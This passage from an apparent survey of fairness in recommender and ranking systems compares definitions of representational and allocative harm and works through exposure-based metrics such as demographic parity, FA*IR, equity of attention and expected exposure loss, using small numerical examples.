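The lists differ less than their lengths suggest. Katzman and colleagues count it as erasure when software tags a picture of marching suffragists with "people", "walking" and "street", ignoring why the women were marching. Shelby and colleagues call the same failure alienation, an idea they took from Katzman and colleagues and found in no other work they reviewed. The agreement between the lists isn't strong evidence that the categories are right, because Shelby and colleagues deliberately adopted the earlier wording to keep terms consistent, and Kong chose the four types that appeared most often in works such as these.

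Shelby and colleagues list three families of harm beyond these two: worse service for some groups of users, harm to relations between people, and damage to society as a whole. Recommenders often provide worse service to some groups, which Ekstrand and colleagues count as an unfair distribution of benefits to consumers.

A recommender can cause most of these harms through selection alone, even when every item it shows is accurate. Kong cites a study in which people who searched for "lesbian wedding" saw mostly heterosexual weddings. A photograph of a heterosexual wedding is unobjectionable on its own, but the page as a whole erased the couples people were looking for. Shelby and colleagues mention a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returned pictures of black women, who need not have done anything to associate themselves with the phrase.

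A system can also misdescribe consumers. Smith, Jayne and Burke (2022) report in *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* that some LGBTQIA+ users of TikTok were careful about which videos they watched to the end. They feared that finishing the wrong one would lead the app to mislabel them and distort the identity they had built there. In Shelby and colleagues' terms, these users were trying to keep control of their self-identification.

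### Effects on people's minds

Under the definition that Katzman and colleagues use, representational harm occurs when a system's output affects people's beliefs, and those beliefs affect a group's standing. Later authors disagree about whether beliefs have to change for harm to occur.

In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) define representational harms as changes in what people think and feel that may leave someone worse off, such as considering fewer careers or becoming more afraid of confirming a stereotype. (They call these changes in "mental representations", which adds a fourth meaning of "representation".) They found that nearly all existing definitions point to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language, which they consider only a symptom of the harm. In one of their examples, an algorithm rates a loan applicant as a credit risk, but the applicant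 gets the loan anyway. The applicant has lost no resource, but if the rating is wrong and makes them think badly of themselves, they have suffered a representational harm.

Chien and Danks also argue that an unflattering association isn't always wrong. A model that treats less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the present economy accurately, and officials could use that description to design better policy. Removing the association might even lead to people getting loans without the support they need.

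Kong, by contrast, holds that any stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or reifying is enough for representational harm. The reasoning comes from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that any one of five forms of oppression is enough to show that a group is oppressed. A stereotype doesn't have to be false to count. Most chief executives are men, but a page of male executives still supports the expectation that powerful jobs belong to men. Kong concludes that representational harms violate *relational equality*, the ideal of a society whose members treat one another as equals, rather than *distributive equality*, the fair sharing of goods and opportunities, which allocative harms violate.

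The two accounts disagree about a visitor who sees the ten male executives and thinks exactly as before. Chien and Danks would find no harm to that visitor's thinking, but for Kong the stereotyping is enough to count as harm. The accounts also differ on the loan applicant, whose case meets Kong's test only if the rating stereotypes or demeans a group.

Kong's test is easier to apply, because an auditor can look for stereotypes in the lists themselves. But it helps little in judging severity, because one stereotyped picture among hundreds meets the test just as a page containing only stereotyped pictures does. Kong also argues that stereotyped lists are wrong because they reinforce social hierarchies. A stereotyped list that nobody sees has no such effect, so it is a difficult case for the theory.

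Chien and Danks can draw on questionnaires that psychologists have validated, for instance for social anxiety or regret over decisions, which do measure degree. But they concede that surveys after every interaction would annoy users and bias the answers, so evaluators will often have to infer changes in what users think and feel from changes in behaviour. Evaluators would then be using the kind of evidence that Chien and Danks criticise, though now as an indirect sign of harm.

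For a recommender, it seems best to treat stereotyping and its effect on people as two claims that need separate support. The contents of a page can establish that it stereotypes women, but researchers have to test people to learn whether it has changed what anybody believes or aspires to, as some have done with image search.

### How the two harms overlap

The invented cases prove that one harm can occur without the other, but not that this is usual. On a hiring site, the provider and the subject are the same person, and a single shortage of places can cause both harms. If the site gives too little exposure to candidates from ethnic minorities, they lose interviews. Ekstrand and colleagues add that recruiters may come to believe such candidates are rarer than they are.

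Published classifications place unequal visibility under both kinds of harm. Mitra (2024), in *Search and Society*, classifies women's low share of image results for occupations as erasure, a representational harm, and unequal exposure in search and recommendation as an allocative harm. In both cases, a group gets too few places in the results, but the evaluator counts the people depicted in the first case and the people who stand to gain from being found in the second. Shelby and colleagues describe erasure as the extreme of under-representation, but they don't set a threshold at which a small share becomes erasure.

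Unfair portrayal can also lead to unfair allocation. Crawford's example was a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names common among black Americans tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant might see such an advertisement and reject the applicant. That outcome is plausible, but the study didn't observe it. Crawford considered the association of black people with crime harmful even when no hiring decision was involved.

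Kong describes a lawsuit in which a group of LGBTQ creators alleged that YouTube's algorithms had wrongly flagged their videos as adult content because they contained words such as "gay" or "transgender", and that this had cost them advertising revenue. If the allegation is right, the label was insulting in itself and also reduced the creators' income. Ekstrand and colleagues give a similar example, which they count as both harms. If a site fails to label a children's book as one, it misdescribes the book, and parents who browse the children's section never find it.

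Researchers have classified popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular, as both an allocative and a representational harm. Smith and colleagues classify it as allocative because providers of less popular items get fewer chances to be discovered. Schirmer and colleagues describe the same loss of visibility as an economic harm to creators and also a representational one, "as their voices and impact are suppressed".

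They state the second classification in passing and don't test it, since their experiments measure how well recommendations match users' tastes. Whether it is plausible depends on who the creators are. An obscure rock band loses listeners and income, but obscure bands are not a social group that others look down on, so the definition used by Katzman and colleagues doesn't apply to them. It could apply to women musicians. Schirmer and colleagues say popularity bias reinforces women's long-standing under-representation in music, and listeners who rarely hear women in a genre may conclude that few women play it well. That would be a representational harm, but showing it would require evidence about listeners' beliefs as well as play counts.

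More exposure isn't always a benefit. Smith and colleagues point out that a recommender can expose LGBTQIA+ creators to targeted attacks by showing their work to a hostile audience. They call this an allocative harm, although nobody has withheld anything from the creators. An exposure metric would count the hostile views as a gain.

Crawford argued that representation is at the root of allocative harm. This is probably true in some cases, such as when a recruiter passes over women because of a stereotype about leadership, but it is too strong as a general rule. A photo site might favour one agency because of a commercial contract, without anyone holding a demeaning belief about the others.

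### Separate evidence and separate remedies

The overlap weakens the idea that every incident belongs in one category, but it doesn't show that one metric can measure both harms. On the invented film service, the same faulty encoding could keep deaf directors' comedies away from comedy fans and file them under "Medical stories". Correcting the encoding might solve both problems, but the service would have to check each separately. It would compare exposure to check the directors' visibility, while somebody would have to look at the films and headings to check the portrayal. Chien and Danks recommend involving psychologists and members of the affected communities in that second check.

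The remedies also differ. A site that gave an agency too little exposure this week can give it more next week, and the totals may even out over a month. More exposure would not correct the misgendering of the author, because moving the novel from rank 3 to rank 1 would sell more copies but also show the wrong pronoun to more people.

Remedies for representational harm can also conflict. Katzman and colleagues note that the obvious way to avoid reifying a group is to remove the tags that name it, but the obvious way to avoid erasing it is to include those tags and apply them correctly. They suggest that the choice depends on what the system is for. A social network might drop a tag that could demean people, whereas a service that describes pictures to blind users might accept occasional mistakes rather than leave a group out.

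Fair exposure adds to this conflict because a group metric requires data on which group each provider belongs to. To compare women's and men's exposure, a photo site must record photographers' genders, and if it guesses them from names or portraits, it risks the same misgendering that the bookshop had to correct. Mitra warns that fairness research may encourage companies to collect more sensitive data about groups that are already under heavy surveillance. Asking people directly avoids guessing but leaves the data incomplete. In Mitra's experience with audits of service to users, these details are often available only for a small, loyal and unusually satisfied minority, so auditing only them can seriously understate the unfairness.

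## Demographic parity as equal exposure

Demographic parity compares approval rates across groups, but a ranked list has no approvals. The usual adaptation compares the average attention that each group's positions in the list are likely to bring.

### From approval rates to exposure

Let vⱼ be the attention weight of rank j, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that the system puts item i at rank j. Singh and Joachims define an item's exposure as the weight it can expect:

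Exposure(i) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ × vⱼ

If the list never changes, this is just the weight of the item's rank. **Group exposure** is the sum over the items in group G:

E(G) = Σ Exposure(i), for every item i in G

Dividing E(G) by the number of items in the group gives its mean exposure, and dividing by the exposure of all items gives its share. For two groups A and B with |A| and |B| items, demographic parity becomes:

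E(A) / |A| = E(B) / |B|

Top-k parity is the special case in which the first k ranks have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of 0. Researchers still use it. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026), for example, subtracts one group's rate of reaching the top k from the other's and treats a difference of zero as parity. If the weights instead decrease with rank, the order within the top k matters too.

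### Six applicants

Singh and Joachims illustrate the sloping version with six applicants for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. With logarithmic weights, the mean exposures are:

men: (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.71

women: (0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.39

The women get 45% less exposure than the men (0.39 versus 0.71), although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower. Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30%. They may have been comparing the groups' shares of total exposure, 64.5% and 35.5%, which differ by 29 percentage points.

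No fixed order of these six people achieves parity. Even with men at ranks 1, 5 and 6, the men's total exposure is 1.74 and the women's is 1.56. The system has to vary the list. If it shows the men-first list half the time and a women-first list the other half, each group's mean exposure is 0.55.

A list's score is the sum of each applicant's relevance multiplied by the weight of their rank. The men-first list scores 2.581 and the women-first list 2.553, so the mixture averages 2.567, a loss of about 0.6%. Alternating men and women, with a coin toss to decide which group starts, also equalises exposure and loses only 0.4%.

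Singh and Joachims have a general method for finding the cheapest mixture. They treat the probabilities Pᵢⱼ as unknowns and use linear programming to find the values that give the highest expected utility while satisfying parity. A standard theorem guarantees that a system can produce those probabilities by drawing from a limited set of ordinary lists. For the six applicants, they report a fall in utility from 3.8193 to 3.8031, which is also 0.4%. (Those totals use natural logarithms and fit relevances 0.02 higher than the ones stated.)

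Parity reduces utility only slightly here because the applicants are nearly equal in relevance. Singh and Joachims also consider men with relevance of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and women with 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The parity solution is the same, because the constraint does not depend on relevance, but now roughly every second person on the list is unsuitable, and the employer loses 21% of the discounted utility. The same problem arose in classification, where the bank had to refuse good borrowers in one group and accept bad ones in the other.

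### Five ways to score parity

*Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) rewrites the published metrics in a common notation, which makes it easier to see how little some of them differ. Below, t is the share that the metric treats as fair for women, and wₖ is the number of women in the first k ranks.

The oldest of the five is **prefix fairness**. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, check who is in the first 10 ranks, the first 20, the first 30 and so on, and give earlier checks more weight:

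(1/Z) × Σ |wₖ/k − t| / log₂ k, for k = 10, 20, 30, …

For t they use women's share of the whole list. Z is the largest value the sum could take for a list with the same membership, so a score of 0 is fair and 1 is as unfair as possible. Suppose a list has ten men and ten women, with three of the women in the first ten ranks. The gap at rank 10 is 0.2, out of a possible 0.5, and there is no gap at rank 20, so the score is 0.4. Seven women in the first ten would also score 0.4, since the formula penalises a surplus as much as a shortage. It also ignores how people are ordered between the ranks where the gap is measured.

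The vertical bars can be replaced with another measure of distance, and the choice can affect the score. Yang and Stoyanovich ranked the defendants in the COMPAS data by their number of prior arrests and compared black defendants with the rest. The simple difference gave a score of 0.23, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also works for more than two groups, gave 0.04.

Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, use a significance test instead. A list passes if, for every k from the first rank to the last:

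F(wₖ; k, t) > α

F is the probability of getting wₖ or fewer heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t, and α is the significance level. For t = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a list needs at least one woman in the first four ranks, two in the first seven and three in the first nine. The test uses neither relevance nor an attention curve. It is also one-sided, so a list of ten women passes.

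The test runs once per rank, so a fair list has many chances to fail it. Over ten ranks, a list built by tossing a fair coin fails about 13% of the time rather than the intended 10%. Zehlike and colleagues therefore lower α as lists get longer, to 0.031 for 40 ranks and 0.0096 for 1,000.

**Attention-weighted rank fairness**, a name that Raj and Ekstrand gave to a measure by Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, compares exposure directly with the target. With two groups and the simplest distance, it is:

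|women's share of exposure − t|

The evaluator chooses the attention curve, the target and the distance function, and a list with a score of 0 counts as fair. The measure can handle several groups and uncertain membership, so a person an auditor thinks is 70% likely to be a woman can count toward the group of women with a weight of 0.7. It ignores relevance. It also scores one list at a time, so an evaluator has to average over lists.

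The *exposure ratio*, which comes from Singh and Joachims' constraint, divides the women's mean exposure by the men's. A ratio of 1 is fair. It works for a single list or a distribution of lists, but it compares only two groups and becomes infinite if the men get no exposure.

*Expected exposure disparity*, from Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, adds up the squares of the groups' exposures, averaged over the lists that the system might show:

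Σ E(G)², over all groups G

For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when all groups have the same exposure. If E(G) is expressed as a share, the minimum for two groups is 0.5. The score does not show which group has less exposure. Diaz and colleagues also apply the formula to single items. They note that a system can minimise the score by shuffling its whole catalogue for every request, which would make the recommendations useless, so they pair it with a measure of how much exposure goes to relevant items.

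The table shows the five metrics for the six applicants and for the recruiter's earlier list, with men at ranks 1 to 5 and women at ranks 6 to 10. The calculations use logarithmic weights where weights are needed, t = 0.5, and α = 0.1 without the correction for repeated testing.

| Metric | Fair score | Six applicants, men first | Ten profiles, men first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix fairness | 0 | No check before rank 10 | No gap at rank 10 |
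| FA\*IR test | Pass | Pass | Fail at rank 4 |
| Attention-weighted rank fairness | 0 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Exposure ratio | 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Expected exposure disparity (shares) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The last three metrics summarize the same two exposure shares in different ways, and all three show about the same inequality in each list. The FA\*IR test gives the lists different results because three men in a row happen by chance one time in eight, while four in a row happen one time in sixteen. A pass therefore means that the evidence of a shortage is weak, but the shortage may still be large. The test suits an auditor who wants to know whether a site's ranking method is biased, but a short list can pass even when the three women on it are all at the bottom.

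### Choosing the target

Each of these metrics needs a target distribution, and some have one built in. Suppose a site lists 80 men and 20 women. Singh and Joachims' ratio compares the groups' mean exposure, so it is satisfied when the women get 20% of the total. Disparity between groups is lowest when the women get 50%, which gives each woman, on average, four times the exposure of each man. Raj and Ekstrand's version of the ratio also has a target of 50%, because it compares group totals. Both this version and the original constraint are called demographic parity.

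The 20% target is women's share of the catalogue. It is also the share of exposure they would get if every order were equally likely, which *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) calls "random exposure". The catalogue is a convenient target because the site already has the data. But if a job site refused to list women engineers, its catalogue would contain few women, and a ranking that gave them few places would score well. For this reason, Sapiezynski and colleagues, who recommend the catalogue or the list itself as a default, want auditors to check how the site gathers and filters its profiles before calculating anything.

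Catalogues also differ from one another. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2023) reports that, among books whose author's gender is recorded, women wrote 31% in its Amazon data and 39% in its GoodReads data. If women got 35% of the exposure on both sites, they would be above the catalogue target on Amazon, below it on GoodReads, and well short of an equal split on both. More than half of the books in each dataset have no recorded author gender, so the true make-up of each catalogue is uncertain.

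Basing the target proportion on an outside population avoids copying the site's own gaps. Sapiezynski and colleagues note that the United States has about 9.5 female certified nurses for every male one, so an auditor could expect roughly that ratio in a search for nurses. No such figure exists for Android developers with three years' experience in Greenville, Alabama. A law or a voluntary commitment can set the target instead, and Zehlike and colleagues expect their target proportion t to come from one of these. Their examples are a US goal that 12% of workers in federal agencies be people with disabilities, and a Spanish rule that at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts be women.

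The remaining option is the groups' share of the *relevant* items, which turns parity into a criterion of merit and belongs with equal opportunity.

Sapiezynski and colleagues found a case in which the choice of target changed the conclusion. They ran the same search on a dating site 672 times and used software to guess each person's race from a photograph. Black people made up 13% of the distinct profiles returned but 16% of the places in an average list, because the site repeated their profiles more often. The lists clearly over-represented black users relative to the 13% target. But the site may have repeated those profiles on purpose, to make up for the fewer clicks that black users tend to get, and only some of the lists favoured black users relative to a 16% target. The software's guesses were rough, and Sapiezynski and colleagues present the case as a demonstration rather than an audit.

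Choosing among these targets is a decision about values. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2021) organises much of its survey around that point and describes the values behind each method. Someone who thinks each provider deserves the same chance has a reason to use the catalogue as the target, but someone who thinks past discrimination kept women out of the catalogue has a reason to reject it.

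Recent work often uses the simplest target without arguing for it. In *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on that adjusts an existing recommender's scores to bring exposure closer to a target, which by default is equal exposure for every provider. They describe this as equal opportunity, but the target ignores relevance, so in classification terms it is demographic parity. One of their datasets has 48,971 beers from 1,645 brewers. A uniform target gives a brewer with one beer as much exposure as a brewer with a hundred. Li and colleagues say that a platform can choose a different target, such as one proportional to catalogue size.

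In their experiments, Li and colleagues add a second target that conflicts with the uniform one. They sort providers by past exposure into a head group (20% of providers), a middle group (60%) and a tail group (20%), and aim to give each group a third of the exposure. Under the uniform target, the groups would get 20%, 60% and 20%. Under equal thirds, an average provider in the head or tail gets three times as much exposure as one in the middle. Li and colleagues account for this mismatch with a term in their mathematics and defend equal thirds as a way to compensate disadvantaged groups, but the middle group is the one that loses exposure relative to the uniform target.

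The add-on made exposure only somewhat more equal. On the beer data, the Gini index, which is 0 when all providers get the same exposure and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of it, fell from 0.94 to 0.85. The recommender's accuracy, measured with a logarithmic discount, fell by 13% on the beer data and by about 6% on a dataset of beauty products. These losses are much larger than the 0.4% for the six applicants, whose relevance hardly differed.

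### Choosing the attention model

Most parity metrics also need an attention curve, which describes how attention falls with rank, and the choice of curve can change which group appears to lose. For example, a list might have a woman at rank 1, men at ranks 2 to 4 and women at ranks 5 and 6. If half of the readers at each rank go on to the next, the women get 56% of the exposure. If 80% go on, the women get 47%. Since half of the people on the list are women, an auditor would find that it favours women under the first assumption and men under the second.

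The same thing happened on the dating site. White users made up 48% of the profiles shown but were at rank 1 in 54% of the lists. Black users appeared more often than their target at most of the other high ranks. With the steepest curves, more lists were unfair to black users than to everyone else, but the reverse was true with somewhat flatter curves.

The logarithmic curve remains popular, and Li and colleagues use it. Sapiezynski and colleagues object that it falls too slowly. In a list of 1,000 results, rank 1 gets only ten times the weight of rank 1,000, so the last ten results together count as much as the first. They cite an estimate that the first result of a Google search gets about 30% of the clicks and the first page about 90%. The logarithmic curve also has no adjustable setting, so it gives the same weights whether someone is looking for a film trailer or hiring an engineer.

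For very short lists, they suggest a flat curve, because people probably read everything. With that curve, the 45% gap between the six applicants disappears. Whether the gap exists therefore depends on how employers read the list, which is an assumption in the example, not a measurement.

Some models make attention depend on what the reader has already found. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021), which describes a shared test for search systems, measures authors' exposure with a *cascade* model. A reader moves down the list with a fixed probability γ at each step, but may stop early after finding something useful:

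weight at rank j = γ^(j−1) × the probability that no earlier item satisfied the reader

If γ is 0.9 and a relevant item satisfies half of its readers, an item at rank 2 has a weight of 0.45 if the item above it is relevant and 0.9 if it is irrelevant. Relevance therefore affects the result even when the metric is supposed to measure only parity, and an author can gain exposure by being listed below irrelevant results.

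The best evidence about attention would come from the site itself. Singh and Joachims suggest estimating attention with an experiment that changes items' positions. Outside auditors can rarely do this because click records are usually private, and eye-tracking studies are expensive and may not apply to a different site. Sapiezynski and colleagues instead propose searching for any attention curve that would make a list fair, then judging whether real users could plausibly behave that way. They tried this on 412 lists of at least 100 candidates from a résumé site. At a tolerance of one standard error, 8% of the lists could not be made fair by any curve of the type they used. At two standard errors, every list could. Even a small study of how many profiles recruiters open would narrow the range of plausible curves and make the test stricter.

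### Grids

All of these curves are for items in a single column, but image searches, shops and streaming services often use a grid. Raj and Ekstrand's 2023 paper adapts attention-weighted rank fairness, and a second metric that accounts for relevance, to a *wrapped grid*, in which one ranked list fills the first row from left to right and continues on the next. Eye-tracking studies of grids have found that attention fades more slowly than in a list, that people skip whole rows, and that they sometimes favour the middle of the screen. Raj and Ekstrand model the first two effects. For slower fading, they multiply an item's usual weight by a factor β for each row before it, up to a maximum weight of 1.

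The effect can be large. Suppose the recruiter's ten profiles appear in two rows of five, with the men in the first row and the women in the second. In a single column, if 80% of readers continue past each rank, the women get 25% of the exposure. In the grid, with β = 1.5, they get 33%.

A phone may have room for only two columns. A site can *re-wrap* the list into five rows of two, which raises the women's share to 46%. Or it can *truncate* each row, which leaves two men and two women on the screen and raises the women's share to 49%, but hides six of the ten people. The list and the ranking method are the same in all four cases. These figures assume that β stays the same when the rows get shorter, which may well be wrong, since a row of two is much easier to take in than a row of five.

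Raj and Ekstrand tested four recommendation algorithms on book data with grids of three to ten columns. Attention-weighted rank fairness changed considerably when they re-wrapped the grid, and re-wrapping and truncating often moved the scores in different directions. Under a given browsing model, switching from a list to a five-column grid changed the scores but kept the algorithms in the same order of fairness. Switching between the cascade model and a fixed rate of decline changed the order, so a company's choice of algorithm could depend on which model it assumed.

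They did not observe any readers themselves, but borrowed their models from research on image search and online shopping. They also left out the layout where each row is a separate list with its own heading, such as "Comedies" or "Because you watched", because they knew of no usable model of how people browse it.

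## Equal opportunity as exposure in proportion to relevance

Parity requires equal average exposure for two groups even when one is far more relevant to the search. In lending, equal opportunity avoids this problem by comparing only applicants who would repay. The equivalent principle for rankings is that equally relevant items deserve equal exposure, and most versions add that more relevant items deserve more exposure.

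### Why one fixed list is not enough

Suppose two applicants suit a job equally well. One must be ranked first, with an exposure weight of 1, and the other second, with a weight of 0.63. Swapping them only changes which applicant gets less exposure. If the site shows the same list to every employer, the gap in their total exposure grows with each search.

The usual measures of ranking quality don't detect this. Diaz and colleagues consider a search in which m of n items are relevant. All orders with the relevant items at the top are equally good for the user, and there are m!(n − m)! of them, or 36 if three out of six people are suitable. A system that always shows the same one of these orders and a system that draws one at random for each search both get the highest quality score, but only the second gives the three suitable people equal exposure on average.

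Attention usually falls much faster than relevance down a ranking, so small differences in relevance can produce large differences in exposure. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) ranked Airbnb listings by their guests' ratings. The ratings differed little, but in a model of attention that fits earlier click studies, each rank got half as much attention as the one above it.

### Proportional exposure for groups

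Singh and Joachims require each group's mean exposure to be proportional to its mean relevance. If U(G) is the mean relevance of group G, the condition is:

(E(A) / |A|) / U(A) = (E(B) / |B|) / U(B)

Among the six job applicants, the men's mean relevance is 0.79 and the women's is 0.76. The men-first list gives the men 0.899 units of exposure per unit of relevance and the women 0.515, a ratio of about 1.75 in the men's favour. The site can bring the ratio to 1 by showing the men-first list about 53% of the time and the women-first list otherwise. The men's mean exposure is then 0.561 and the women's 0.540, so the women get 4% less exposure for 4% less relevance. This 53:47 split is close to the 50:50 split that parity needed.

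That mixture is fair but not the cheapest for employers. To find the cheapest, Singh and Joachims use the same linear program as for parity, with the new fairness condition in place of the old one. Its unknowns are the 36 probabilities Pᵢⱼ, and with uᵢ for relevance and vⱼ for the weight of a rank, the task is to maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ × Pᵢⱼ × vⱼ

subject to the fairness condition and two others. Each applicant's probabilities must add up to 1, because everyone needs a place, and so must each rank's, because every rank needs one applicant. Mathematicians call a table with these properties *doubly stochastic*. All the conditions are linear in the unknowns, so standard software can find the best table without comparing mixtures of all 720 possible orders.

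The site then has to turn the table into lists. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that every doubly stochastic table is a weighted average of ordinary rankings. At most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings are needed for N items, or 26 for six applicants. For each search, the site picks one of these rankings at random, with a probability equal to its weight. One optimal solution for the six applicants alternates men and women, starting with a man 57% of the time. It reduces employers' utility by 0.40%, compared with 0.43% for parity.

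Each employer still sees a single order. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search gets the same list. This is less confusing, but exposure then evens out only across employers.

Sometimes no fair mixture exists. In the variant of the example where the men's relevance is about 0.8 and the women's about 0.02, proportionality requires the men's mean exposure to be 40 times the women's. The highest ratio any order of the six applicants can reach is 1.8, with the men listed first. Singh and Joachims suggest adding items from neither group to fill the ranks between the men and the women. Logarithmic weights fall so slowly that this would take more than a hundred quadrillion extra applicants, but seven are enough if the weights drop to zero after rank 10.

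A group condition also leaves inequality within each group. In the alternating solution, the top man gets an exposure of 0.84 and the third man 0.37, although their relevance is 0.80 and 0.78. The top woman gets 0.79, while the second man, who is slightly more relevant, gets 0.47. Singh and Joachims acknowledge the inequality within groups and note that their method also works with groups of one. Treating each of the six applicants as a separate group would give exposures between 0.53 and 0.57, which is almost a random shuffle, and would reduce utility by 0.7%.

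### Attention added up over many lists

Biega and colleagues start from individuals. In their definition, a sequence of rankings is fair if every person's total attention is proportional to their total relevance:

Aᵢ / Rᵢ = Aⱼ / Rⱼ, for every pair of people i and j

Aᵢ is the attention that person i has received over all the rankings so far, and Rᵢ is the sum of their relevance scores. Biega and colleagues scale both so that each ranking distributes one unit of attention and one unit of relevance. They then measure unfairness as the total gap:

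Σ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|, over all people i

In the men-first list, the top man gets 30% of the attention but has 17% of the relevance, so his share of attention is 0.13 more than he deserves. The absolute gaps for all six people add up to 0.30. If the site shows the same list again, the total doubles to 0.61, and it grows with each further repeat.

Their method instead chooses each new list to keep the running total as low as possible. After the men-first list, the last woman is furthest behind and the top man furthest ahead, so the best second list is the reverse of the first, which leaves the total at 0.31. To protect users, the system may choose only lists whose quality is at least a set fraction of the best list's. The reversed list keeps about 98% of the utility, so it would pass a 95% threshold.

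Biega and colleagues tested this on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using review scores as relevance. Many listings had tied scores, so the system could improve fairness at first without losing quality. But when only the top listing got attention, unfairness returned to nearly zero only about once every 1,728 searches in Geneva and every 4,529 in Hong Kong, which is the number of listings in each city. A host in Hong Kong who needs a booking this month might wait too long for the top spot.

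This approach, called amortising, also allows a system to compensate people in the wrong searches. Diaz and colleagues warn that it may raise an item's exposure for users who need something else. A pianist who got too little attention in searches for jazz could receive the rest in searches for heavy metal, and the totals would balance. The quality threshold limits this but doesn't rule it out. *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with totals by comparing how attention is distributed across queries.

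### An ideal random ranking as the target

Diaz and colleagues measure each query separately and do without proportionality. Their ideal system knows the relevance of every item and draws at random from all the orders that never place a less relevant item above a more relevant one. An item's *target exposure* is the average it would get from that system. If three of six applicants are suitable and the others are not, each suitable applicant's target is the average weight of the top three ranks, or 0.71. The metric, *expected exposure loss*, adds up the squared differences from the target:

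Σ (exposureᵢ − targetᵢ)² = Σ exposureᵢ² − 2 Σ exposureᵢ × targetᵢ + constant

The first term on the right is the disparity score from the discussion of parity, and the second is the relevance measure that Diaz and colleagues pair with it.

When relevance has several grades, the ideal system always puts the higher grade first, however small the difference. The result for the six applicants therefore depends on how finely assessors grade them. If assessors call all six "suitable", every order is ideal, each applicant's target is 0.55, and the men-first list has a loss of 0.29. If each difference of 0.01 counts as a separate grade, the men-first list is the only ideal order and its loss is zero. Diaz and colleagues note that if lower grades go mostly to authors from under-represented groups, the target gives those authors too little exposure, and suggest using a different target.

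They also tested ways of randomising a list. *Plackett–Luce sampling* draws the top item with a probability that depends on its score, removes it, draws the next, and so on. It gave relevant items more exposure than random swaps did at every level of disparity, on both search and film data.

Later work also compares exposure with a target. In the shared test described in *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track*, each system returned many rankings per query so that the organisers could average authors' exposure across them. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* extends the comparison to a table with an entry for each user-item pair.

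The table compares the three approaches, using logarithmic weights for the last row.

| | Singh and Joachims | Biega and colleagues | Diaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main unit | Groups | Individuals | Individuals, with a group version |
| Fair exposure | Proportional to relevance | Proportional to relevance | Average under an ideal random ranking |
| Where it must balance | Within a query | Over all queries so far | Within a query |
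| Men-first list, shown every time | Ratio of 1.75 | Unfairness grows by 0.30 per list | Loss of 0.29 with one grade, 0 with six |

Raj and Ekstrand prefer expected exposure loss because it can handle more than two groups and uncertain group membership. Where few relevance judgments exist, they suggest the measure by Biega and colleagues, which uses the system's own predictions. This solves the problem of missing data, but it means auditing the system against its own predictions. If those predictions underrate women, the audit will also underestimate how much attention women deserve.

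### Relevance as merit

All three approaches treat relevance as a measure of what an item or person deserves. Zehlike and colleagues classify proportional exposure as *formal* equality of opportunity, which rewards merit as measured and does nothing to correct errors in the measurement. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* sets out five conditions that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them this way:

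- *Credibility*: items with higher true relevance get higher scores.
- *Consistency*: the scores settle down as the system gets more data.
- *Stability*: retraining the model with a different random start gives similar scores.
- *Comparability*: the ratios between scores match the ratios between true relevances.
- *Availability*: every item has an unbiased score.

The study tested these conditions by simulation on three collections of 50,000 items each. Two were synthetic, with equal numbers of men and women and five grades of relevance. The third contained Wikimedia articles for a single query, grouped by whether they concerned Europe. Simulated users clicked according to an item's rank and relevance, and a model learned to predict relevance from their clicks. To correct for position bias, the model gave extra weight to clicks at ranks where people rarely look. The study repeated this with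 ten random seeds and compared the predictions with the true relevance.

The scores passed the tests for credibility, consistency and stability in all three collections. They failed the tests for availability and for comparability of individual items. The rank correlation between true and predicted relevance was 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27, below the study's threshold of 0.3. Predicted relevance was much closer to true relevance when averaged over groups. In the Wikimedia data, the ratio between the two groups' relevance was 1.04 with true scores and 1.02 with predicted ones. Switching from true to predicted relevance therefore changed the group fairness ratios only slightly, for example from 2.18 to 2.21.

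Some of these verdicts depend heavily on how the researchers tested each condition. The scores passed on credibility because the median prediction rose with each grade, but the predictions overlapped a lot between grades, and a correlation of 0.09 is a poor result for credibility too. The failure on availability is less worrying because the test compared a continuous score with relevance in a few fixed grades, and with so many items it would almost always find a difference. The low correlations are more serious because proportional exposure for individuals needs accurate ratios, and these scores often got even the order wrong.

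The simulated conditions were also favorable to the system, because users had no prejudice and the two groups in the synthetic data were equally relevant by design. If real employers clicked less often on women's profiles, they would create an error that more data could not remove. Even without prejudice, when one group made up as much as 90% of the synthetic data, the fairness ratio was off by about 0.1 in some cases, and the system could look fairer than it was.

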